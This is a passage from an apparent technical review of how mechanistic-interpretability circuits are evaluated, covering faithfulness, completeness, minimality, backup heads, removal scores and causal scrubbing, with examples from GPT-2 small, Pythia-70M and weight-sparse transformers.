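This makes experiments that remove only one group at a time misleading. In the measurements of Gong and colleagues, ablating the Name Movers alone caused a drop of 0.28 and ablating the backups alone caused a drop of 0.30, so either group looks dispensable. Ablating both caused a drop of 1.30. Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing, but they did not test this.

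### The three criteria

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, and let F(M) be the same average for the full model M. C∖K is the circuit without the components in a set K, and M∖K is the model without them.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

**Completeness** requires the gap to stay small after the same ablation in both. For every subset K of C, this quantity, which Wang and colleagues call the incompleteness score, should be small:

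|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Suppose a model contains two separate subcircuits, either of which is sufficient for the task, and a researcher has found only the first. That circuit is faithful. But if K is the whole first subcircuit, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model can still do the task with the second subcircuit, so the gap is large. The researcher doesn't need to know what the missing components are to run this test, because K contains only components already in the circuit. For the same reason, a large gap shows that the circuit and the model differ but doesn't identify the components responsible.

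**Minimality** requires every component to matter. For each component v in C, there should be some subset K of the remaining components for which this quantity is large:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K accounts for redundancy. If a circuit contains two subcircuits that can each produce the behaviour, removing one component of the first changes nothing because the second still works. But if K is the second subcircuit and has already been removed, removing that component destroys the behaviour.

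Completeness is much harder to establish than minimality. It is a claim about every subset of the circuit, so one subset on which the circuit and the full model disagree refutes it, and testing a sample of subsets cannot prove it. This circuit has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one takes two ablation runs over many sentences. Minimality needs only one suitable subset for each component, so 26 well-chosen subsets are enough.

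### How the circuit scored

The gap between model and circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose K by drawing ten subsets at random, taking each group of heads in turn, and searching for subsets that maximized the gap. The small gaps for the random subsets and the groups, including the Name Movers, suggested that the circuit was complete.

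The search was greedy, so it built up K one head at a time and never reconsidered a choice. At each step it drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added to K the one whose removal left the largest gap between the circuit and the model. It found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the intact model's logit difference, the measure of its preference for the right name. The circuit also recovers 87 percent of that logit difference, but the match is a coincidence.

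The circuit failed its hardest test, as the paper acknowledges. The largest gap between circuit and model may be larger than the one reported, because a greedy search can miss the worst subset. The paper also describes the search as maximizing this gap, but the algorithm in its appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

The sets that the search found are hard to interpret because they mix heads from different groups. One contains two Name Movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and another contains a Negative Name Mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Large gaps from ablating a single group would have suggested a missing backup for that group, but the gaps from these mixed sets don't point to anything that specific. Wang and colleagues left them to future work.

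For comparison, Wang et al. also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has no Backup Name Movers or Negative Name Movers and only some of the induction and duplicate token heads.

| Test | 26-head circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gap for random subsets and whole groups | Small | Much larger, with the model ahead |
| Gap for subsets found by greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

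The naive circuit is better by faithfulness alone, probably in part because the effects of the heads it omits offset each other. The 26-head circuit scores 4.07 without the two Negative Name Movers, more than the full model, so omitting them can offset the loss of heads that help. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads shows that the naive circuit is incomplete, but both circuits fail under the greedy search. A yes-or-no completeness criterion would therefore reject both and hide a real difference in quality.

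The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set K such that ablating the head after K changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the full model's. The size of the effect varied greatly. Ablating one duplicate token head after the other two lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60, whereas ablating one of the weakest backups lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only once all the Name Movers and negative heads had been ablated. Increases count as well as decreases. With two of the Name Movers already ablated, ablating the third raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that the third one matters.

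An incomplete circuit can still be informative. Since the circuit works by detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected the model to struggle when both names occur twice. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day," before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence itself wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

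### Objections to the definitions

Niels and Iván point out in a LessWrong post that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case. If K is the empty set, nothing is ablated from the circuit, and the incompleteness score becomes |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness score. Every unfaithful circuit is therefore also incomplete, and knowing that it is incomplete may add nothing to what its faithfulness score showed.

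Any doubt about faithfulness therefore also applies to completeness. Miller and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit much less faithful than reported when they isolated it more precisely. F is also an average over sentences, so a circuit that scores 2 too high on half of them and 2 too low on the other half has a faithfulness gap of zero. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead compared the output probabilities of circuit and model on individual inputs and looked at the worst cases. They found that the indirect-object circuit failed to match the model even on some ordinary sentences from the task.

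Niels and Iván also object that the formula only removes components. The natural way to check whether something is missing would be to add components and see whether the circuit improves.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, did both for a circuit of 18 heads in Gemma-2 9B, a much larger language model. The task is addition with every answer raised by one, so after "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. The score is the logit of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the logit of 7. The model averages 7.17 after examples of normal addition and −1.26 after the altered examples. The circuit alone scores 0.56 after the altered examples, which covers 78.4 percent of the distance between the two averages, though a positive score means that it still gives 6 a slightly higher logit than 7. When they ablated random and greedily chosen subsets from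 both the circuit and the model, their scores rose and fell together but usually differed somewhat, and the paper judged the circuit "partially complete".

They then tried adding each head outside the circuit. Six heads improved the score noticeably, and adding all six raised the recovered share to 89 percent. Adding a seventh lowered it to 82 percent. The seventh head has the same attention pattern as one of the circuit's main groups, so it may well take part in the computation. Whether to include it depends on whether the goal is the most faithful circuit or one that contains every relevant head.

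#### The constant subcircuit

Niels and Iván give an example of a circuit that becomes complete when it loses a component. The model adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A performs the task by itself, a second node always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The two constants cancel, so the model's answer is right. Ablating a node sets its output to zero, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

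| Circuit | Score alone | Largest gap to the model for any K | Does every node matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The circuit of A and +1 gives wrong answers because nothing cancels the +1, so it is already incomplete when K is empty. Removing the +1 node makes it complete, even though "incomplete" ordinarily means that something is missing. The table also shows that two circuits of different sizes, one inside the other, can both be faithful, complete and minimal. The minimality criterion does not rule out the larger one because it tests one node at a time, and here removing nodes is harmless only when the whole pair is removed.

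The example as stated depends on zero ablation, because replacing a constant node with its average changes nothing. But mean ablation has the same problem if the two nodes vary from input to input and still cancel, because replacing one with its average leaves the other's variation uncancelled. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where the Negative Name Movers partly cancel the Name Movers.

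#### Granularity

Whether the full model counts as minimal can also depend on the choice of units. If a researcher treats −1 and +1 as a single node, removing that node never affects the score, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the model minimal again, although the computation is the same. Niels and Iván find it especially odd that splitting has this effect, since a finer description should reveal more removable parts.

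The indirect-object circuit gave a more expected result. Every head passed the minimality test, but Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the edges between components and found that about 20 percent of them could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. To decide whether an edge mattered, they added a random path to the circuit, removed an edge from that path, and measured how much the score changed. They judged a circuit edge unnecessary if removing it changed the score no more than removing the random one did.

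Their three tests avoid the search over subsets. The first tests minimality. The second checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often on individual inputs. The third checks whether the rest of the model, with the circuit knocked out, performs independently of the intact model. This third test is close to the one that later papers call completeness, which takes less computation. The indirect-object circuit fails all three tests. Two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand, so that the correct circuit was known, pass all three, which suggests that the tests are strict but possible to pass.

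### Whether dormant backups belong in an explanation

The all-subsets test requires a circuit to contain backups. Niels and Iván illustrate this with a task that needs two steps. Node A does the first, and node B₁ does the second while suppressing B₂, which could also do it. The circuit of A and B₁ is faithful but incomplete, because ablating B₁ disables the circuit but not the full model, where B₂ takes over. Only the circuit with all three nodes passes the test. They call the requirement to include backups a design decision that one can argue for or against.

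The case against including B₂ is that it does nothing while the model runs normally. Someone who asks how the model arrived at "Mary" wants to know what happened in that run, and B₂ had no part in it. Including backups could also make the circuit keep growing. Once the circuit includes a backup, K can include it too, and any backup to that backup must then be added. In a highly redundant model, the complete circuit could become too large to be much use as an explanation.

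The argument for including self-repair in the explanation is that people use circuits to predict the effects of interventions. A developer who deleted the three Name Movers to stop GPT-2 small from naming the recipient would find the behaviour almost unchanged. Researchers also test circuits by ablation, so they need to know how ablation affects the rest of the model to interpret their results. Gong and colleagues argue that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to cover how the model redistributes the work after a failure.

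For GPT-2 small, the dispute matters less than the toy example suggests, because the backups are already active in the intact model. They contribute 0.57 in favour of the right name, and ablating them alone hurts performance about as much as ablating the Name Movers alone. There is therefore reason to mention them even in an explanation limited to normal operation. A component that is completely inactive until another fails is a harder case. Whether to include it depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover damaged versions of the model.

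### Conditional co-ablation

Measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here w is the push toward the right answer, q is 1 while the primary components work and 0 when they are ablated, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so the gradient with respect to b and the effect of ablating the backup alone are both zero. A component with the same activation that isn't in the formula gives identical measurements. The backup makes a difference only when q is 0.

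Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head twice, once in the intact model and once after the ablation of a chosen set S of primary components. Write z for the logits, with a subscript for whatever has been ablated. The score of head u is the growth in its effect:

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S∪u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and ignoring any shift common to all logits. Subtracting the second term removes the importance that a head already had in the intact model. Scoring the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the Name Movers takes 283 ablation runs, compared with the millions of subsets in the all-subsets test, but the researcher has to choose S.

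With the three Name Movers as S, the growth score ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best standard attribution method that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracks that of the Name Movers did almost as well as the growth score, at 93 percent. The growth score's success depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the Name Movers in damage when removed, effect on the output and depth in the network. When they removed these sets instead, the growth score averaged about 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

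They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backup branch. Their measure of incompleteness is

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|

It compares how much removing the Name Movers lowers the model's score with how much it lowers the circuit's score. This requirement is much weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, because it covers one removal instead of all of them. It also compares changes in the scores rather than the scores themselves, so a circuit that starts far below the model can get a perfect completeness score if its score falls by the same amount. Comparing changes has the advantage of separating completeness from faithfulness, which Niels and Iván had asked for.

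| Circuit | D(C) | Documented backups among the added heads |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete circuit | 0.47 | – |
| Plus eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 on average |
| Plus the eight heads with the most growth | 0.24 | 4 |
| Plus the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 | 1 |
| Documented circuit, for comparison | 0.30 | 8 |

Adding the eight heads halved the incompleteness, bringing it below that of the documented circuit. Only four of the eight are documented backups, which fits the earlier finding that other heads do much of the compensating.

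The fourth row ranks heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier importance. It has the lowest incompleteness but includes only one documented backup. Gong and colleagues also ablated the Name Movers while holding selected heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not react. Holding the eight heads with the most growth reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, while holding the eight from the fourth row reduced it by only 0.03. This shows a weakness in the measure, because a circuit can match the model's response to a removal without containing the heads that produce that response.

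They therefore ablate the selected heads together with the Name Movers as a further check, and compare the outcome with ablating the documented backups and the Name Movers. They describe the match as close, but the logit differences in the two outcomes are 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, and the documented ablation lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. The match is better on the output probabilities as a whole.

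The method also gives useful but imprecise results elsewhere. Gong and colleagues applied it to induction heads in eight other language models. In every model, ablating the selected heads along with the primary ones did more damage than ablating random heads. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than ablating the model's next-strongest induction heads. In GPT-2 small, they compared the growth scores with a direct measure of how much each head repairs. They tested four kinds of removed heads, each with three sentence or sequence formats. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

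## Completeness as what remains when the circuit is removed

Many later papers replace the all-subsets test with a single experiment. They ablate the whole circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If little remains, they call the circuit complete.

### Why researchers gave up the search over subsets

Each component added to a circuit doubles the number of subsets to check. A circuit of 86 components, a modest size for one built from learned features, has about 8 × 10²⁵ subsets. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) call the exact calculation intractable. They also reject the usual shortcut of testing a few random subsets because the estimate is unreliable, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives the same reason. Wang and colleagues' work on the indirect-object circuit supports this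 objection, since they found the circuit's worst failures only by greedy search.

Yu and colleagues instead measure how accurately the model performs the task using only the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit. They credit the idea to De Cao and colleagues and to Bayazit and colleagues. They report that circuits from earlier search methods do badly on this measure, because the model still performs adequately without them.

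Their own search method, DiscoGP, has the removal test built in. It learns an on-off switch for every weight and every connection by minimizing three losses together. The first makes the circuit reproduce the model's answers and the second keeps the circuit small. The third, the completeness loss, is for each input

−(1/n) × Σₖ log p(yₖ)

where p(yₖ) is the probability that the complement gives to label k, out of n possible labels. The loss is lowest when the complement gives every label the same probability. With two labels, an even split costs 0.69 and a 90–10 split costs 1.20, whichever label gets the 90. This is stricter than asking for low accuracy. A complement that confidently chose the wrong label would have an accuracy of zero, but it would still carry information about the task.

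*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) sets out the same three-part objective for speech models. When the removal test is part of the search, a good score on it is weaker evidence of completeness than it would be for a circuit found another way.

### Two ratios

Marks and colleagues put faithfulness and the removal test on a common scale. Let m(C) be the average score on the task when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit C. The score of the intact model is m(M), and m(∅) is the score when they ablate every component. Then

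faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Their completeness is the same ratio for the complement, M∖C:

removal score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a removal score of 0. The floor, m(∅), can be nonzero because averages over the task's own sentences preserve what those sentences have in common. Marks and colleagues describe m(∅) as the performance of a model that has information about the task but not about the specific input.

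Suppose the intact model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 2.5 and the complement 1.5. Faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8, and the removal score is (1.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 0.4. The two scores need not add up to 1. If the model has two separate ways of doing the task and the circuit contains only one of them, both scores are 1.

Either ratio can exceed 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences whose beginnings can mislead the reader, such as "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long". They annotated a circuit of 155 features for this type of sentence, with a faithfulness score of 0.20, and one of 65 features for a related type, with a score of 3.48. The second circuit alone moves the output more than three times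 as far from the floor as the full model does, which can happen when a circuit omits components that push the output the other way. Hanna and Mueller take both scores as a sign of missing features and do not claim to have annotated the full mechanism. A score close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features.

The full model, treated as a circuit, gets a perfect score on both ratios. The scores are therefore informative only alongside the circuit's size, and Marks and colleagues plot them against it.

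### The two extreme subsets

Both ratios are special cases of the all-subsets test, provided the components and their replacement values are the same. That test requires this gap to be small for every subset K of the circuit:

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

When K is the whole circuit, nothing of the circuit remains, and the gap is |m(∅) − m(M∖C)|, the absolute value of the removal score's numerator. When K is empty, the gap is |m(C) − m(M)|, and dividing it by m(M) − m(∅) gives the distance between faithfulness and 1. In the numerical example, these gaps are 1.0 and 0.5. The newer pair of scores therefore covers only the largest and smallest subsets, and it takes four measurements regardless of the circuit's size.

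If a circuit is missing a parallel subcircuit, removing the whole circuit is enough to expose the omission, because the removal score is 1 instead of 0. Wang and colleagues used this case to motivate their test.

A backup for only part of the circuit can escape both scores. In the two-step example of Niels and Iván, node A does the first step, B₁ does the second, and B₂ takes over if B₁ fails. Take the circuit that contains only A and B₁:

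| Ablated from both | Circuit of A and B₁ | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works |
| B₁ | Fails | Works |
| A | Fails | Fails |
| A and B₁ | Fails | Fails |

The circuit lacks B₂, yet the first row gives a perfect faithfulness of 1 and the last row a perfect removal score of 0. Only the row for B₁ shows the omission. The sets that the greedy search found in GPT-2 small were also intermediate. The two described earlier contained four and five of the circuit's 26 heads.

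The removal test can also pass a circuit that is far too small. In the same example, a circuit containing only A has a removal score of 0, because nothing works without A, but its faithfulness is also 0. A removal score of 0 shows that the behaviour depends on the circuit, but not that the circuit contains everything the behaviour depends on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves a general version of this, in which the smallest circuit that passes the removal test differs from the smallest that passes the faithfulness test.

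### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues applied both ratios to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. In the simplest of the four sentence structures, the verb directly follows the subject. The other three include a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have".

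To choose the circuit's nodes, they estimated how much the score would change if a node took the value it has on the partner sentence. They used a version of integrated gradients, taking the gradient at ten points between the two values. They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons the same way.

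| | Feature circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour | About 1,500 neurons explain half |
| Removal test | Ablating a few nodes eliminates the behaviour | The same effect takes hundreds of neurons |

They measured faithfulness on new sentences and only from layer 2 onward. Early components mostly respond to particular words, so those found on one set of sentences may not matter for sentences with other words. This choice is reasonable, but the scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the circuits contain the right early components.

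The comparison with neurons is less one-sided than it appears, because a feature circuit can include error nodes, which carry whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One error node can carry 512 numbers, while a neuron carries one. Marks and colleagues say the two cannot be fairly compared, and they repeat the measurement without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupts the model and limits how faithful any circuit can be, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs is less disruptive.

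The removal result is more robust, because ablating a few features eliminates the behaviour even with all the error nodes intact. The unexplained part of the activations is therefore necessary for much of the model's performance but cannot produce agreement by itself.

The word "neuron" is also used broadly here, for any single coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream and of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues later got circuits about 100 times smaller from the activations inside the MLP blocks than from the blocks' outputs. The gain in interpretability is easier to accept. Human raters, most of them probably machine-learning researchers, scored the interpretability of features important for agreement at an average of 62 out of 100, and that of the corresponding neurons at 30.

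Marks and colleagues annotated one circuit by hand, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They set a high threshold to keep the work manageable, which left 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause and help move information about the subject to the clause's end. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it recovers about a fifth of the model's performance above the floor.

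That is low compared with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour. But the claim summarises four sentence structures, and a single structure may fall well below the average. The removal test would be a poor guide to how much the annotation leaves out, since a few well-chosen nodes are enough for a good score.

### Scales that run in opposite directions

A good completeness score is low in some papers and high in others. For Marks and colleagues, and for Arora and colleagues, lower is better and 0 is perfect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* defines completeness as the divergence between the outputs of the damaged and the intact model, so higher is better.

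Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a third scale and another name. They also study subject-verb agreement, and they define necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit:

necessity = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / m(M)

A perfect necessity score is 1. They describe necessity as conceptually similar to completeness, reasoning that ablating everything should typically leave almost no preference. If m(∅) is exactly zero, necessity is 1 minus the removal score. Otherwise the two can differ, as in the numerical example above, where necessity is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5, and 1 minus the removal score is 0.6.

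| Paper | Name of the score | Quantity measured after removal | Perfect circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | Completeness | Share of the performance above the floor that survives | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Functional completeness | Accuracy on the task | Chance level |
| Yao and colleagues | Necessity | Share of the preference that is lost | 1 |
| *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* | Completeness | Divergence from the intact model's output | As high as possible |

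Another drawback of the divergence is that it covers the probabilities of all tokens. Yu and colleagues object to using it for faithfulness because it penalises a circuit for changes that have nothing to do with the task. In the removal test, such changes improve the circuit's score instead. Removing a component that the model needs for all text would raise the score a lot, even if the component does nothing specific to the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* also reports accuracy, which reduces the problem.

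### Eleven neurons and the word "eat"

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at a time, which forces the neurons to specialise. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2.

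Lower is better on this scale too, but the scores are ratios of probabilities, with no floor subtracted. The circuit alone gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93 (0.95 × 0.98). With the 11 neurons set to zero, the rest of the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 0.20 (0.2 × 0.98).

It is unclear how much of that 0.20 comes from neurons missing from the circuit. The ablations affect only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and may favour "eat" on their own. If the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.05 with every MLP neuron ablated, the removal score of Marks and colleagues would be (0.196 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 0.16. If that probability were 0.20, the score would be close to zero.

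The faithfulness of 0.95 is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. First, Korznikov and colleagues kept adding neurons until the circuit reached that value, so it is as much their stopping criterion as a result. Second, large differences in log odds become small differences in probability near 1. The log odds of "eat" against all other tokens are about 3.9 in the full model but 2.6 for the circuit alone, only two thirds as much. Removing the circuit lowers the log odds from 3.9 to −1.4, a large effect that the 0.2 somewhat understates.

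The scores also come from a single prompt, so they don't show that these neurons handle hunger in other stories. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, a separate circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 0.95, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

### What the replacement value leaves in place

Both scores depend on what the ablation destroys. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that one common type of ablation hides parts of the circuit. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero, so that each neuron has few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

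A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right completion, with every node outside it set to its average over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing them from the model severely impaired its performance on the tasks, and removing larger circuits did only slightly more damage.

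In one task, the model must predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable, depending on whether the program created it as a set or as a string. Each pair of prompts uses the same variable name and differs only in the variable's type. Activation patching replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. A node that copies the variable name to the end of the prompt has the same value in both, so patching does not change it. The model needs this node to look up the right variable, but a circuit that omits it performs just as well when tested by patching.

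Mean ablation, which replaces the node with its average over the training text, does destroy the name, so the circuit has to include the node. Gao and colleagues conclude that mean ablation leads to much more "complete" circuits than activation patching, using the word in its everyday sense of leaving nothing out. In their early experiments, patching made it much easier to get good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits.

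The averages that Marks and colleagues used fall between these two because they preserve what the task's sentences have in common. Averages over all training text also remove much of this shared information, so a circuit has to do more of the computation.

Three of the circuits were simple enough for Gao and colleagues to interpret by hand. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. These central components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably take part in other computations too.

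A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and the size of the average indicates how deeply the list is nested. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average, and the model should close it with too few brackets. The full model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Checking this prediction tests the explanation on inputs outside the task, which neither faithfulness nor the removal test does.

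The bracket circuit, however, does not include every component that contributes to the task. The third attention layer seemed to amplify a signal from the second, so Gao and colleagues left it out and rescaled the second layer's signal to compensate. They judged the redundancy harmless, but they warn that rescaling can hide other computations when researchers use it freely. Leaving the layer out is sensible for a reader who wants to understand how the model does the task, but it makes the circuit fail the all-subsets test.

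They also adjusted the scale and offset of each pruned circuit's logits before measuring its loss, and say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The weight-sparse models used in this approach also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with any others that the explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, even the part of this test that covers supposedly irrelevant nodes was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unusual activation should harm performance far more often than help it, so a circuit is unlikely to look better than it is. Averaging could still remove variation that the model relies on, and they use the removal test as a partial check for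 this.

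## Loss recovered and the share left unexplained

Researchers also report what percentage of a model's loss an explanation recovers, and what percentage of a graph of the model's computation comes from features rather than reconstruction error. Both are limited as measures of completeness. The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on what counts as 0 percent, and a graph can come entirely from features even if nobody understands it.

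### Causal scrubbing on a small hypothesis

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the test that the circuits of Gao and colleagues fell short of. Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a list of activation swaps that should not hurt the network's performance if the explanation is right. The explanation has to specify what information each part of the network carries. If a part carries only the answer to some question about the input, its activation on any other input with the same answer should work equally well. If a part is irrelevant, its activation on any other input should work.

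Redwood, an AI safety research group, illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C are irrelevant. One run of the test goes like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for scoring the output.
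2. D's answer for this input is yes. Draw another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), and use it in place of the reference for everything that leads up to D.
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's answer is yes and B's is no. Draw a separate input that matches each answer, say (4, 9, 1) for A and (7, 2, 5) for B, and a random input for C.
4. A should depend only on the first number, so give it the 4 together with the second and third numbers of a random input. Do the same for B with its 2.
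5. Compute A, B and C, then D from these, then the output from D. Record the loss against the reference input's label.

Both numbers in the reference input were above 3, but D now receives a yes from A and a no from B. If the hypothesis is right, this makes no difference to the output. If it is wrong, some of the swaps destroy information that the network uses, and the loss rises. The researcher averages the loss over many such runs. The test is demanding because every path through the network gets its own input. In one of Redwood's experiments, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

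Redwood expresses the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_shuffled is the loss when the intact model's outputs are scored against the labels of other, randomly chosen inputs. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and random pairing corresponds to having no explanation. They warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It can be negative or exceed 100%, and they use it mainly to compare hypotheses.

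### A high percentage with a loss worse than guessing

Redwood applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Its researchers hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. This hypothesis recovered 93 percent of the loss. When the researchers added claims about how the three heads get their information, the figure fell to 72 percent.

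The intact model's loss is 0.0003 and the shuffled loss is 4.30. The scrubbed loss for the more detailed hypothesis is 1.22, so its score is (4.30 − 1.22)/(4.30 − 0.0003), or 72 percent. But 26 percent of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26 percent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. It would score 87 percent on the same scale. If this constant guess were the baseline instead, the more detailed hypothesis would score about −113 percent.

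The shuffled loss is so high because the model is nearly always confident. With shuffled labels it is still right 61 percent of the time, but its loss on each wrong answer is about 11 nats. One of the researchers conceded that the original write-up should have included the comparison with a constant guess. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the swaps make the model less accurate without making it less confident, and they expected that rescaling its outputs alone would beat the constant guess by a wide margin. They may well be right, but the 72 percent figure does not establish this.

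A worse test can also raise the score. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so its score should normally be lower. Yet the score for one hypothesis about the third head rose from 77 to 84 percent when the researchers divided the head's input into several terms and swapped each separately. The head was picking up signs of imbalance that the hypothesis did not account for, and mixing terms from different strings diluted those signs. The researchers did not consider the improvement legitimate. They suggest letting an adversary require that terms be swapped together whenever the hypothesis allows it.

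Redwood Research acknowledges that an incomplete explanation can also pass if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, like the Negative Name Movers, because omitting them can offset the omission of components that help. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also discusses the objection that the method can't distinguish between hypotheses that compute the same function. A reply there points out that this is not true in general. A hypothesis that spells out the steps of quicksort in several nodes will fail on a model that uses merge sort, even though both algorithms produce the same sorted list.

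### Induction heads

Redwood's researchers used a different baseline in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They studied a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLP blocks. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Dursley" appeared earlier as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the head helps the model predict "ley" after the next "urs".

An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies a value from the position that matches best. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the token embeddings, while the key comes from a first-layer head that records the preceding token. The second "urs" therefore matches the position of "ley", whose preceding token was "urs".

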